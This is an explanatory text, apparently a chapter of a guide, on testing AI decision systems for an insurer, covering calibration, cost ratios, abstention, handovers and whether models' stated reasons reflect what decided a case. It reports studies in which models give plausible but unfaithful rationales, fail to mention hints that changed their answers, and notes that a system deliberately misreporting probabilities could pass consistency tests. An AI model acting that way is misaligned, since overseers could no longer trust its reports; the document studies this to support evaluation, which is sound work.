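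Unlike the actions, the stated probabilities were affected more by a new subject than by a new description of the costs. After training for direct answers, the excess shift was only 2 to 12 points. A new description added at most 2 points, while a new subject doubled or tripled the shift. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on car claims and then uses it for medical ones, the evaluator should check for shifted probabilities first. If the instructions change how they describe the costs, wrong actions are the more likely fault.

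### Bets against a model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested larger commercial models as well as small open ones. They asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, then offered bets on them at the odds from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model bet in line with its forecast at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts in most cases.

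GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models chose the ideal stake every time when the bet was on a fair coin, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain this result. But the models may have changed their forecasts after seeing the market odds, and the experiment can't rule this out. Market odds are evidence, and the models gave their forecasts before they saw them. Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance and learns that the market odds imply 25% might sensibly lower their estimate. Pal and colleagues told the models to bet according to their own beliefs, but compared the bets with the earlier forecasts. Asking for a second probability with each bet would have shown whether the model had changed its forecast or bet against it.

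The paper also includes experiments without market odds. In one, models had a search tool that the prompt described as reliable, with instructions to use it only if they were unsure. Most used it only somewhat more often when their confidence was low. In another, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong, and the models sometimes abandoned answers they had been confident in and defended ones they had doubted.

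A model's calibration only weakly predicted whether it would act on its confidence, with an average correlation of 0.17 across the experiments. Stated confidence and agreement among repeated samples were about equally well calibrated, but agreement predicted the models' actions better, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. An insurer that chooses a confidence measure for its calibration alone may therefore get numbers that are only weakly related to the system's actions. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the measures may be partly at fault, since none of them necessarily captures what the model relies on when it acts. The models they tested are also old by now.

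### Recovering the cost ratio from decisions

Often nobody has given the system a cost for each kind of error. The evaluator can then infer from its decisions the cost ratio that best explains them. If a system refers nearly every claim with a stated probability above 25% and closes nearly every claim below that, it behaves as though its threshold were 25%. The cost ratio is (1 − threshold)/threshold, or 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the system acts as though a missed review were three times as bad as a needless one.

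Real systems don't switch so cleanly. Yamin and colleagues therefore use a standard model from economics in which the better option is more likely but not certain. For two actions, it becomes:

log-odds of referring = p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP

The right-hand side is the expected saving from referring the claim. A computer searches for the two costs that make the observed decisions most probable. Suppose it finds c_FP = 10 and c_FN = 30 for the insurer's system. At a stated probability of 25%, the two terms cancel and the system refers half of the claims. At 15%, the log-odds are 4.5 − 8.5 = −4, so it refers about 2% of them. At 35%, the log-odds are +4, so it refers about 98%. Only the ratio of the costs is meaningful here. Doubling both would leave the threshold at 25% but make the switch from closing to referring sharper.

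At the insurer's intended ratio of 10, the system should refer the claims it rates between 9% and 25%, but it closes most of them.

Random errors in the stated probabilities have little effect on this estimate. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical recovered ratio changed by at most 2.5%. A consistent bias is more serious. If the system writes 5% for claims it treats as 20% risks, it will appear to refer claims at very low probabilities, and the evaluator will conclude that it is more cautious than it is.

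A system's self-reported cost ratio is no substitute for the recovered ratio. For four models, the self-reported ratios matched only 24% to 58% of their decisions, while the recovered ratios matched 61% to 82%.

### Emergency triage as a test of priorities

Yamin and colleagues used this method in their triage study to investigate why ChatGPT Health had under-triaged so many emergencies. The model might have failed to identify them, or it might have identified the risk but set its threshold for recommending emergency care too high. They tested six GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models at three reasoning settings each, giving 18 configurations. They asked each configuration for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, whether the patient should go to the emergency department now.

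The main comparison tested four models on 576 versions of the original vignettes, including 64 clear emergencies. Lowering the probability threshold for sending someone to hospital catches more emergencies but also sends more people unnecessarily, and an ROC curve plots this trade-off. The area under the curve was between 0.95 and 0.99 for all four models, so their probabilities separated emergencies from other cases very well. One of the four was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health.

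| | Emergencies sent to the emergency department | Other patients sent there |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | About 10% |
| The other model families, with no stated costs | 94–100% | 12–28% |

ChatGPT Health's results are consistent with a bias against sending people to hospital. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. They conclude that much of the under-triage came from an implicit preference against referral.

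This is good evidence that the priorities mattered, but it does not show that a high threshold was the whole problem. If it had been, ChatGPT Health would lie on GPT-5-mini's curve. It lies below the curve, so GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies with the same number of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may not have applied one consistent set of priorities. They could not test this because that version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions. They also asked a yes-or-no question where the original study offered four levels of urgency, and the 64 emergencies came from only two scenarios. On a wider set of 1,248 versions, with borderline cases counted as emergencies, the same four models had lower areas under the curve, from 0.88 to 0.94.

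The recovered default weightings are useful regardless of how one explains ChatGPT Health's behavior. Without instructions about how to weigh the two errors, all 18 configurations weighted missed emergencies more heavily than needless visits, but the weighting ranged from moderate to strong depending on the model and its reasoning setting. A hospital that upgrades its model or lowers the reasoning setting may therefore change its triage policy without intending to.

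### How well models follow stated costs

An insurer can try to replace the default by writing the costs into the instructions. The triage study tested this with seven ratios, ranging from a missed emergency being 100 times less serious than a needless visit to 100 times more serious. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning turned on followed the stated ratio closely across most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. The two Claude models always adjusted their decisions in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted theirs when reasoning was off. Stating the probability threshold instead of the costs made little difference.

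Older models were less reliable. In the medical study that introduced recovered cost ratios, GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Other attempts moved in the right direction but undershot or overshot the target.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, devised a check that any evaluator can reuse. They gave four older open models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient had a high or low risk of diabetes. A model should become more likely to answer "high" as the stated cost of a missed case rises from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and more likely to answer "low" as the cost of a false alarm rises from 2 to 20 times that of a missed case. A model that only reacts to the larger number will shift its answers in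 the same direction both times. The researchers call this comparison the mirror test and pair it with a coherence test, which checks whether the answers shift in the right order across all the ratios in between.

The researchers tested four models with three phrasings of the costs, and only two of the 12 combinations passed both tests. From the models' internal activity, the researchers could predict diabetes about as well as conventional statistical methods do (an AUROC of about 0.83) and could tell which error the prompt had described as worse. The models therefore had the information they needed but failed to combine it correctly.

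Changes of wording affect the decisions of more capable models less. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden identities and forecasts of social science experiments, wording the same decision as a probability threshold, as a pair of costs and as a bet. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was a bet. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the intended threshold. Some reluctance to bet could be defensible as ordinary caution about risk, but an insurer would still want the same claim to get the same treatment when the instructions are reworded.

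The insurer could instead have the model state only a probability and let ordinary software compare it with the threshold. This removes any inconsistency between the probability and the action. Because most of the models in the triage study were poorly calibrated, the threshold should come from past claims that specialists have reviewed. The evaluator tries each possible threshold on those claims and keeps the one with the lowest total cost, which may be well above or below 9%. That threshold will keep working only while the system ranks claims well and its probabilities keep the same relation to the real risk.

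### A test for unknown costs

Leaving the decision to software has a drawback if the stated probability omits information that the model would have used in deciding for itself. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such omissions that doesn't require knowing the costs. The stated probability should reflect all the information the system has about whether the event is true, so once the evaluator knows the probability, learning the action should not help to predict the truth.

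Suppose the system gives 200 claims a 20% probability of needing review. It refers 100 of them, of which 32 need review, and closes the other 100, of which 8 do. Since 40 of the 200 need review, the 20% looks perfectly calibrated. But the referred claims are four times as likely to need review as the closed ones, so the system must have used information in the files that affected its actions but not its stated probability. If software referred all 200 claims or none of them, the insurer would lose that information.

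Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four models and four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and problem failed, and recalibrating the probabilities did not help.

To see how serious the failures were, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the truth from the stated probability, then added the action as a second input and measured how much the prediction error fell.

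| Model | Average fall in prediction error when the action is added |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

For the stronger models, the stated probability contained most of the information in their actions. Adding the action clearly improved the prediction in only eight of the 16 combinations. But the averages hide large differences between problems. Adding DeepSeek-R1's action reduced the error by 22% for heart disease and not at all for diabetes, so an insurer can't assume that a good result on car claims will hold for medical ones.

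The test assumes that the costs are the same for every case. A missed review may cost far more on a large claim than on a small one, so a sensible system would refer large claims at lower probabilities. If its probabilities for large claims are also slightly off, its actions will carry information beyond its stated probabilities, and it will fail the test even though it acted sensibly. The evaluator can avoid this by testing large and small claims separately.

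A companion test checks whether the stated probability affects the action at all. With two actions, the evaluator runs a monotonicity test, which sorts the claims into five groups by stated probability and checks that the share referred never falls from one group to the next. With three actions, one of which is to defer, the evaluator looks for any consistent set of costs under which the choices move in the right direction as the probability rises. The choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations. In another six, the results were compatible with no movement between some groups. In the remaining one, Llama 4 Scout's choices on the fever cases moved the wrong way.

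Passing both tests shows only that some rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities could have made the same choices on those cases. A system that deliberately misreports its probabilities could pass if it did so skilfully enough. A system that states random numbers and acts at random would also pass the test of extra information, because its actions contain no information about the truth. Yamin and colleagues prove that no test of stated probabilities and actions can establish more than these two do, unless the tester has access to the model's internals or makes assumptions about its costs.

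### Consistent decisions that are still wrong

All of these methods compare the system's actions with its own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted only the jobs it could do would earn about 50 cents per offer on average, while one that accepted every job would roughly break even.

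Every model made roughly the choices that would maximise expected utility if its stated chance of success were correct. Utility here is not the same as money, because a cautious model may give more weight to losing $1 than to winning $1, as many of the larger models did. But all the models overestimated their chances, which made their decisions worse. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident through nine consecutive offers, even though it could see its earlier failures, and its profit remained near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the offers and made more money, although it became no better at telling which jobs it could do.

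An insurer's system could make the same mistake in the other direction. If it estimates a 2% chance that a claim needs review, for claims that need review 20% of the time, it will close them all, and its belief-conditional decision error will be zero. Only a calibration test against real outcomes would reveal the problem.

A system with accurate probabilities can also apply the wrong costs consistently. If its instructions say that both errors are equally bad, a coherent system will close every claim below 50%, including the one rated 20% at the start, and still pass the mirror test, the monotonicity test and the test of extra information. No measurement of the system can show that the cost ratio should have been 10, because that depends on what the errors cost the insurer and the claimants. Yamin and colleagues point out that, in triage, a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably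 use different ratios. The evaluator can recover the ratio the system acts on and show it to the head of claims, who has to say whether it is right.

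## Testing when the system declines, asks or hands over

So far the insurer's system has had two options, referring a claim to a specialist or closing it. Many systems can also leave the decision open. The insurer's system might pass the claim to a claims handler, who chooses between referral and closure, or write to the claimant for a missing document. An evaluator needs to know whether the system leaves the right claims open, and whether the people who receive them decide them better than the system would have.

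### Three reasons not to decide

A system may have one of three reasons not to decide a claim itself. It may have low confidence because the file is complete but the evidence is finely balanced, in which case someone with better judgement should look at it. Or the file may lack information that would settle the matter, such as a medical report. Passing the claim to a handler then achieves little, because the handler gets the same incomplete file and somebody still has to obtain the report. Finally, the decision may be outside the system's authority. If only a manager may reject a claim above £50,000, the system must refer any such rejection to a manager, however high its confidence.

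Limits of authority apply to people too. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, imagine an accident victim who asks a friend about the deadline for filing a complaint. If the friend is a corporate lawyer who isn't authorised to practise in that jurisdiction, giving any answer may break professional rules.

Each reason calls for a different next step, so the system should record which one applies, and the evaluator should test each with its own cases. To test limits on the system's authority, the evaluator can copy an easy claim, raise the sum from £49,000 to £51,000, and add a letter stating that a manager has already approved the decision. Rejecting the claim above the limit is a fault even if the claim deserved rejection. Ordinary software can enforce a limit on the sum without relying on the model, but not a rule such as "pass on anything that suggests fraud", so rules of that kind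 need the most testing.

### The reject rule and the utility score

The standard rule for low confidence goes back to Chow, who formalised the trade-off between making errors and declining cases. The system should decide a case only if the probability p that its answer is right exceeds a required confidence t. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a score that rewards this behaviour. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and declining scores 0:

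expected score of answering = p × (1 − t) − (1 − p) × t = p − t

Answering has a higher expected score than declining exactly when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above the threshold t. At t = 0.8, a wrong answer loses 0.8 points and a right one gains 0.2, so one error cancels four right answers.

Three measures describe the result over many cases. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself. The selective error rate is the share of wrong decisions among those cases. The utility score is the average score per case:

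U = ((1 − t)C − tE)/N

Here C is the number of correct answers, E the number of errors and N the number of all cases, including those the system declined. Suppose a system faces 1,000 cases at t = 0.8 and either answers them all or declines 400:

| | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error rate | Right answers as a share of all cases | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 800 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
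| Declines 400 | 540 | 60 | 60% | 10% | 54% | 0.06 |

If the system answered the other 400 cases, it would get 260 of them right, or 65%, which is well below the required 80%. Its plain accuracy would still be higher if it answered everything, because declining scores the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right can only improve the score.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 24% right, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, but it got 75% of the questions wrong, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. At t = 0.8, their utility scores would be −0.55 and −0.16. Both are below zero, so a user with that requirement would have been better off with a system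 that declined every question.

The rule in this simple form treats all errors alike, which doesn't suit the insurer, for whom a miss costs 10 and a needless review costs 1. Closing a claim that has probability q of needing review costs 10q on average, and referring it to a specialist costs 1 − q. Suppose passing a claim to a handler costs 0.3 in staff time, and the handler's mistakes cost another 0.4 on average. The system should then hand over a claim only when closing it and referring it would each cost more than 0.7, which means when q is between 7% and 30%. A rule to hand over every claim on which the system is less than 80% sure would pick those with q between 20% and 80%. The handlers would get many claims that should plainly go to a specialist, and the system would keep the hardest ones, where q is near 9% and closing and referring cost about the same.

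### The risk-coverage curve

If the insurer raises the required confidence, the system decides fewer claims and usually makes fewer errors on them. A risk-coverage curve plots the selective error rate against coverage at every confidence threshold.

System E stated the same confidence every time, so any threshold makes it decide either all 100 cases, with an error rate of 30%, or none. With a threshold of 80%, System F decides the 70 cases in which it was 90% confident and gets 7 wrong, an error rate of 10%. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, point out that even a badly calibrated system can choose perfectly which cases to decide if it is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

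The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. The evaluator sorts the cases from most to least confident, calculates the error rate among the first case, the first two and so on, and averages these rates. If five answers in that order are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the area is about 0.20. The area would be 0.13 if both errors came last and 0.71 if both came first, because an early error counts in every later rate. But the area averages over levels of coverage that the insurer would never use. If the handlers can take 200 of 1,000 claims, the error rate at 80% coverage matters more than the area.

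Good results on one kind of case may not carry over to another. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, answer trivia questions, and trained a separate selector to judge which answers to release. Compared with using the model's own recalibrated confidence, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the selective error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, without retraining, the selector again beat the model's confidence but scored worse than declining every question.

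### Whether it declines the right cases

A system can lower its selective error rate just by declining a lot, so the evaluator also has to find out what it would have done with the cases it declined. Zong and colleagues do this in two stages. The model first answers or declines, and then, for each question it declined, it must give its best guess. This shows how many wrong answers it withheld and how many right ones it withheld needlessly. Here are their results for GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure facts:

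| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Share of wrong answers withheld | Share of right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |

The simple instruction to admit uncertainty gave the lowest error rate, but it led models to withhold more than half of the answers they would have got right. Its effect also varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, while a small Llama model answered 0.2%.

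Adding the last two columns and subtracting 1 gives a single measure, on which random declining scores 0 and perfect selection scores 1. The simple instruction scores 0.35 and the confidence threshold 0.48. The I-CALM prompt combines a request for a confidence figure, a few principles about honesty, and stated payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining. If p is the probability that its answer is right, a model that maximised its expected payoff would answer when 2p − 1 > 0.4, which means when p is above 70%. The prompt beat the best alternative by 28.7% on average over three models, though not on GPT-5 mini, where it scored 0.44.

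The insurer can run the same test by requiring the system to make a provisional decision on every claim it hands over. Handlers needn't see this decision, and the insurer can later use it to check whether their decisions are better.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, measures guessing with 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and business. Each model answers every question once, from memory and without tools. Reasoning models run at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.6 unless their developer recommends another. GPT-5.6 Luna then grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The company defines the hallucination rate as

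incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates on the test's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4% each.

Readers can easily mistake the hallucination rate for the share of answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, leads the leaderboard with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right, so its hallucination rate is above 50%, but only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong. Its utility score would be about 0.06 at t = 0.8 and negative at t = 0.9, so even the leading model guesses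 too often on these questions for a user who needs answers to be right nine times in ten.

A model can get a low rate by declining most questions. That is presumably how LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, got 8%, one of the three lowest rates. The evaluator should therefore read the rate alongside accuracy. The current question set dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. The test also covers only recall, so a model that declines a question about an obscure statute may still fill in a date that is missing from a claims file.

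### Noticing what is missing

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the six small models in their experiment on probabilities and actions would identify when a decision lacked a necessary fact. In half of the cases, they replaced the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss, or both with irrelevant sentences of the same length. For the student who might drop out, for example, the prompt said that the support takes about 45 minutes to arrange, but not the cost of arranging it for a student who doesn't need it. The correct response was to state the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

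When the untrained models had to answer directly, they identified the situation correctly in only 11% to 43% of cases. A model that always reported that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples helped the larger models, but none got above 87%.

Yamin and colleagues then trained each model as a gate that checks whether a decision is possible before anyone makes it. The gate was right in at least 93% of cases for five of the six models and in 85% for the smallest Gemma model. But on complete cases, the trained gates chose an action that contradicted their own probability estimate 12% to 27% of the time. The researchers therefore had the gate pass complete cases to a second model, trained only to apply the costs. For five of the six models, this combination got both steps right in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with at most 30% for any untrained model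 that answered directly.

An insurer could copy this design, but the same gate might not work because these gates were trained to detect two particular numbers. A claims file can lack a medical report, a policy schedule or one page of a police statement, so the evaluator has to remove each of these from complete files and check whether the system detects that it is missing.

### Asking the right question

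A system that detects missing information still has to ask for the right thing, and researchers have started to test AI agents on this. NVIDIA's When2Call, which Artificial Analysis uses in its index of decision models, checks whether a model calls a tool, asks a follow-up question or says that it can't help.

To test whether a system asks for missing evidence, the evaluator takes claims on which specialists agree, removes one decisive document from each, and lets the system ask a question before it decides. If the system asks for the missing document, a script supplies it. If it asks for something else, the script returns a message that the item isn't available. The evaluator then counts how often the system asked, how often it asked for the right item, and how often its final decision matched the specialists'. The test should also include complete claims, because a system that always asks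 for another document would do well on the incomplete ones but delay payment on the rest.

The evaluator can still calculate what a question is worth when nobody has removed a document. Suppose a claim has a 20% probability of needing review, and referring it costs 0.8 on average. A medical report would raise the probability to 80% in one case out of five and lower it to 5% in the other four. The insurer would refer the claim in the first case, at an expected cost of 0.2, and close it in the other four, at 0.5 each. The average cost would be 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44. The report saves 0.36, so the system should request it if the delay and paperwork cost less than that. A question whose answer could only move the probability to 15% or 25% is worth nothing, because the system would refer the claim either way.

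### Systems with a built-in option to defer

Some systems have three outputs from the start. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, describes a small model that answers YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided") and learned the third answer from examples. One clear advantage over a confidence threshold is that the model can give TBD with high confidence when the file doesn't support a decision, for example because the medical report is missing.

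The test used 44,597 pairs of sentences. The right answer was YES if the first sentence supported the second, NO if it contradicted it, and TBD if it did neither. For instance, "The manager approved one new project this quarter" doesn't establish that the manager approved all of them. The model answered YES or NO to 68% of the pairs and deferred the rest by answering TBD. Of its YES and NO answers, 16% were wrong, and well over half of those errors were on pairs it should have deferred. It answered YES or NO to 20% of the pairs it should have deferred, and it deferred 9% of the pairs that had a definite answer.

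A confidence threshold would catch only some of these mistakes, because the model's average confidence was 74% when it wrongly answered YES instead of TBD. Chandrasekaran found that setting aside the least confident tenth of cases improved performance on the rest, so a threshold can be used alongside the built-in TBD output. The paper compares the model with the same model forced to answer YES or NO, which must get every TBD case wrong, so it does not show that a built-in output is better than a threshold alone. Chandrasekaran also works for the company behind the model, and the sentence pairs used in the test are far simpler than claims.

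An insurer comparing the two designs should run both on the same claims and set each system to decide the same share of those claims itself. It can then compare their costs and check whether the system with a built-in output sends incomplete files back to the claimant and difficult ones to a handler.

### What happens after the handover

A handover is only useful if the person who receives the claim decides it better than the system would have, by enough to pay for the time. The system's provisional decisions make this easy to check. Suppose it hands over 200 claims, and specialists later review them all:

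| Who decides the 200 claims | Misses | Needless reviews | Staff time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 5 | 110 | 0 | 160 |
| Handlers with enough time | 4 | 40 | 60 | 140 |
| Handlers with a backlog | 7 | 40 | 60 | 170 |

With enough time, the handlers save 20, but three more misses make the handover a waste. The evaluator should therefore test handlers at the workload they will have in practice. If they can manage only 100 claims well, the system should send them the 100 where they improve decisions most, which may not be the 100 with the lowest confidence.

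Handlers who see the system's recommendation may follow it when they shouldn't, which researchers call over-reliance. The rate at which they overrule the system doesn't measure this. A handler who approves 98% of recommendations may be careless, or the recommendations may be good. The evaluator needs claims with known answers, some of which carry a deliberately wrong recommendation, and should assign them to handlers at random. Suppose the results are as follows:

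| What the handler sees | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| The file alone | 80% |
| The file and a correct recommendation | 92% |
| The file and a wrong recommendation | 50% |

If the system is right in a share r of cases, handlers who see its recommendations will be right in 92r + 50(1 − r) per cent. This exceeds the 80% they achieve without recommendations only when r is above about 71%. A system could easily be right that often across all its claims but not on those it hands over, because they are the hardest for it. If it is right on only 65% of them, as in the earlier example of the 400 declined cases, its recommendations would lower the handlers' accuracy from 80% to about 77%. In that case, the insurer should hide the recommendation until the handler has made a first decision.

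Handlers will probably be more careful than usual if they know they are being tested or if every third file contains a planted error. The evaluator should plant errors rarely, spread them over several weeks of ordinary work, and intercept the affected claims before anyone pays or rejects them. Collecting enough cases this way takes longer, but a short test on a quiet morning would be poor evidence of how carefully handlers check their two-hundredth claim of the week.

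## Testing whether the stated reasons are the ones that decided the case

Suppose the insurer's system refers a claim and gives as its reason that the radiologist's letter reports a fractured vertebra. The explanation is plausible because the letter exists, the fracture is real and a specialist would accept the argument. It is faithful only if the letter led the system to refer the claim. System D could write equally plausible memos about medical letters, even though it based its decisions on the regional office's header.

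*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. System D's memos had both faults because they left out the header and cited the letter. Removing or reversing the cited evidence exposes unsound explanations, but finding incomplete ones takes other tests.

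People give unfaithful explanations too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) mentions experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. The paper is about how language models explain human decisions, but its main point also applies when a model explains its own. A fluent rationale shows skill at writing rationales, and anyone who claims that it explains the decision needs further evidence.

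### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the file and what the model has already written. If the system writes "refer" and then gives its reasons, those reasons can't have affected the decision, because they didn't exist yet. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) calls this order decide-then-explain. The reasons may still be accurate, but they are a reconstruction, and many reconstructions fit the same decision. *Recon* (2026) gives the example of someone who orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order, but only the second explains why the person didn't ask for water.

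Reasons written before the answer can affect it, so they are somewhat better evidence of what decided the case than reasons written afterwards. But the model can still use the whole file when it answers, and the header may have led it to choose "refer" before it wrote the reasons, in which case they are a justification for a conclusion it had already reached.

Models sometimes seem to make a choice before they write the reasons for it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call a tool. In some cases the probes could predict this before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards the other choice, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and its reasoning often justified the new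 choice.

Other models seem to decide as they write. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene or abstain. Before the model reasoned, probes predicted its decision little better than a baseline that used only the text, but after the reasoning their AUROC was 0.976. A version that answered directly had already decided at the start (AUROC 0.997). An evaluator therefore has to test the particular system in the format it normally uses. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain itself can change its decision.

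### Adding a cue that should not matter

A cue is information that should not affect the decision. The evaluator adds it to the file, reruns the system and, if the decision changes, checks whether the reasons mention the cue.

Suppose the insurer adds a note to 1,000 claims from a colleague in the sales department who hasn't read the file: "Looks routine to me." The note changes 120 decisions, and the system's reasons mention it in 30 of them. The acknowledgement rate is the share of changed decisions in which the reasons mention the cue's effect:

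acknowledgement rate = 30 / 120 = 25%

The other 90 explanations mislead the reader, because they give medical or contractual grounds for decisions that would have been different without the note.

Some of the 120 changes would have happened without the note. If ten decisions change in the same direction when the insurer reruns the claims without it, the note accounts for only about 110 of the changes. Even if all ten chance changes are among the 90 whose explanations don't mention the note, 80 explanations are still misleading.

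The rate also needs to be read alongside the number of changes. A second system might change 400 decisions and mention the note in 300 of them. Its acknowledgement rate of 75% looks much better, but it produces 100 misleading explanations instead of 90. The evaluator should therefore also report misleading explanations as a share of all claims:

share of claims changed × (1 − acknowledgement rate)

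This is 0.12 × 0.75 = 9% for the first system and 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% for the second.

### Cue tests from 2025 to current models

The best-known cue test is a 2025 Anthropic study that put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. It also reports that the unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a reader could not treat detail as a sign of honesty.

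Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to it. One method of scoring the reasoning searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges. The other had a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The first method put the overall acknowledgement rate at 82.6% and the second at 69.7%. By the second method, individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The two methods disagreed most about the hints that resemble ordinary social pressure:

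| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A data tag beside the question gives this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

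A model can easily write "the professor believes it is B" and then argue for B as if it had worked out the answer on its own. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement. An insurer has to decide in advance whether a mention alone should count.

The acknowledgement rate also depends on which text the evaluator reads. Many systems write private reasoning before a shorter answer for the user. In Young's rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the private reasoning and 28.6% of the visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If the insurer's staff see only the final memo, the evaluator should calculate the rate from the memo.

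Anthropic's documentation for several 2025 models described such tests as no longer informative, because newer models rarely followed the hints. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, in *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* and found that every model still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them more often than most but rarely mentioned them, although GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often. The newest commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned some hints that the summary left out. The insurer's staff would also see only the summary, so those mentions wouldn't help them.

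All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes find the right answer on a second attempt without any help. Removing questions where this happened reduced the gap to 19 points. The insurer should therefore use both notes that favour the correct decision and notes that favour the wrong one. A test with only wrong notes would probably make the explanations look more complete than they are.

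The Redwood researchers could not reproduce the 2025 results for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because of the choice of judge. Claude Opus 4.8 rated R1's reasoning as far more faithful than the original study had, while the older Claude 3 Opus came close to the original figure. In one case, R1 worked through a question on contract law, reached answer B, and added that the data tag confirmed it. Claude 3 Opus counted this as an acknowledgement that the tag had influenced the answer, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not, because R1 had reached B by its own argument. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's name and instructions.

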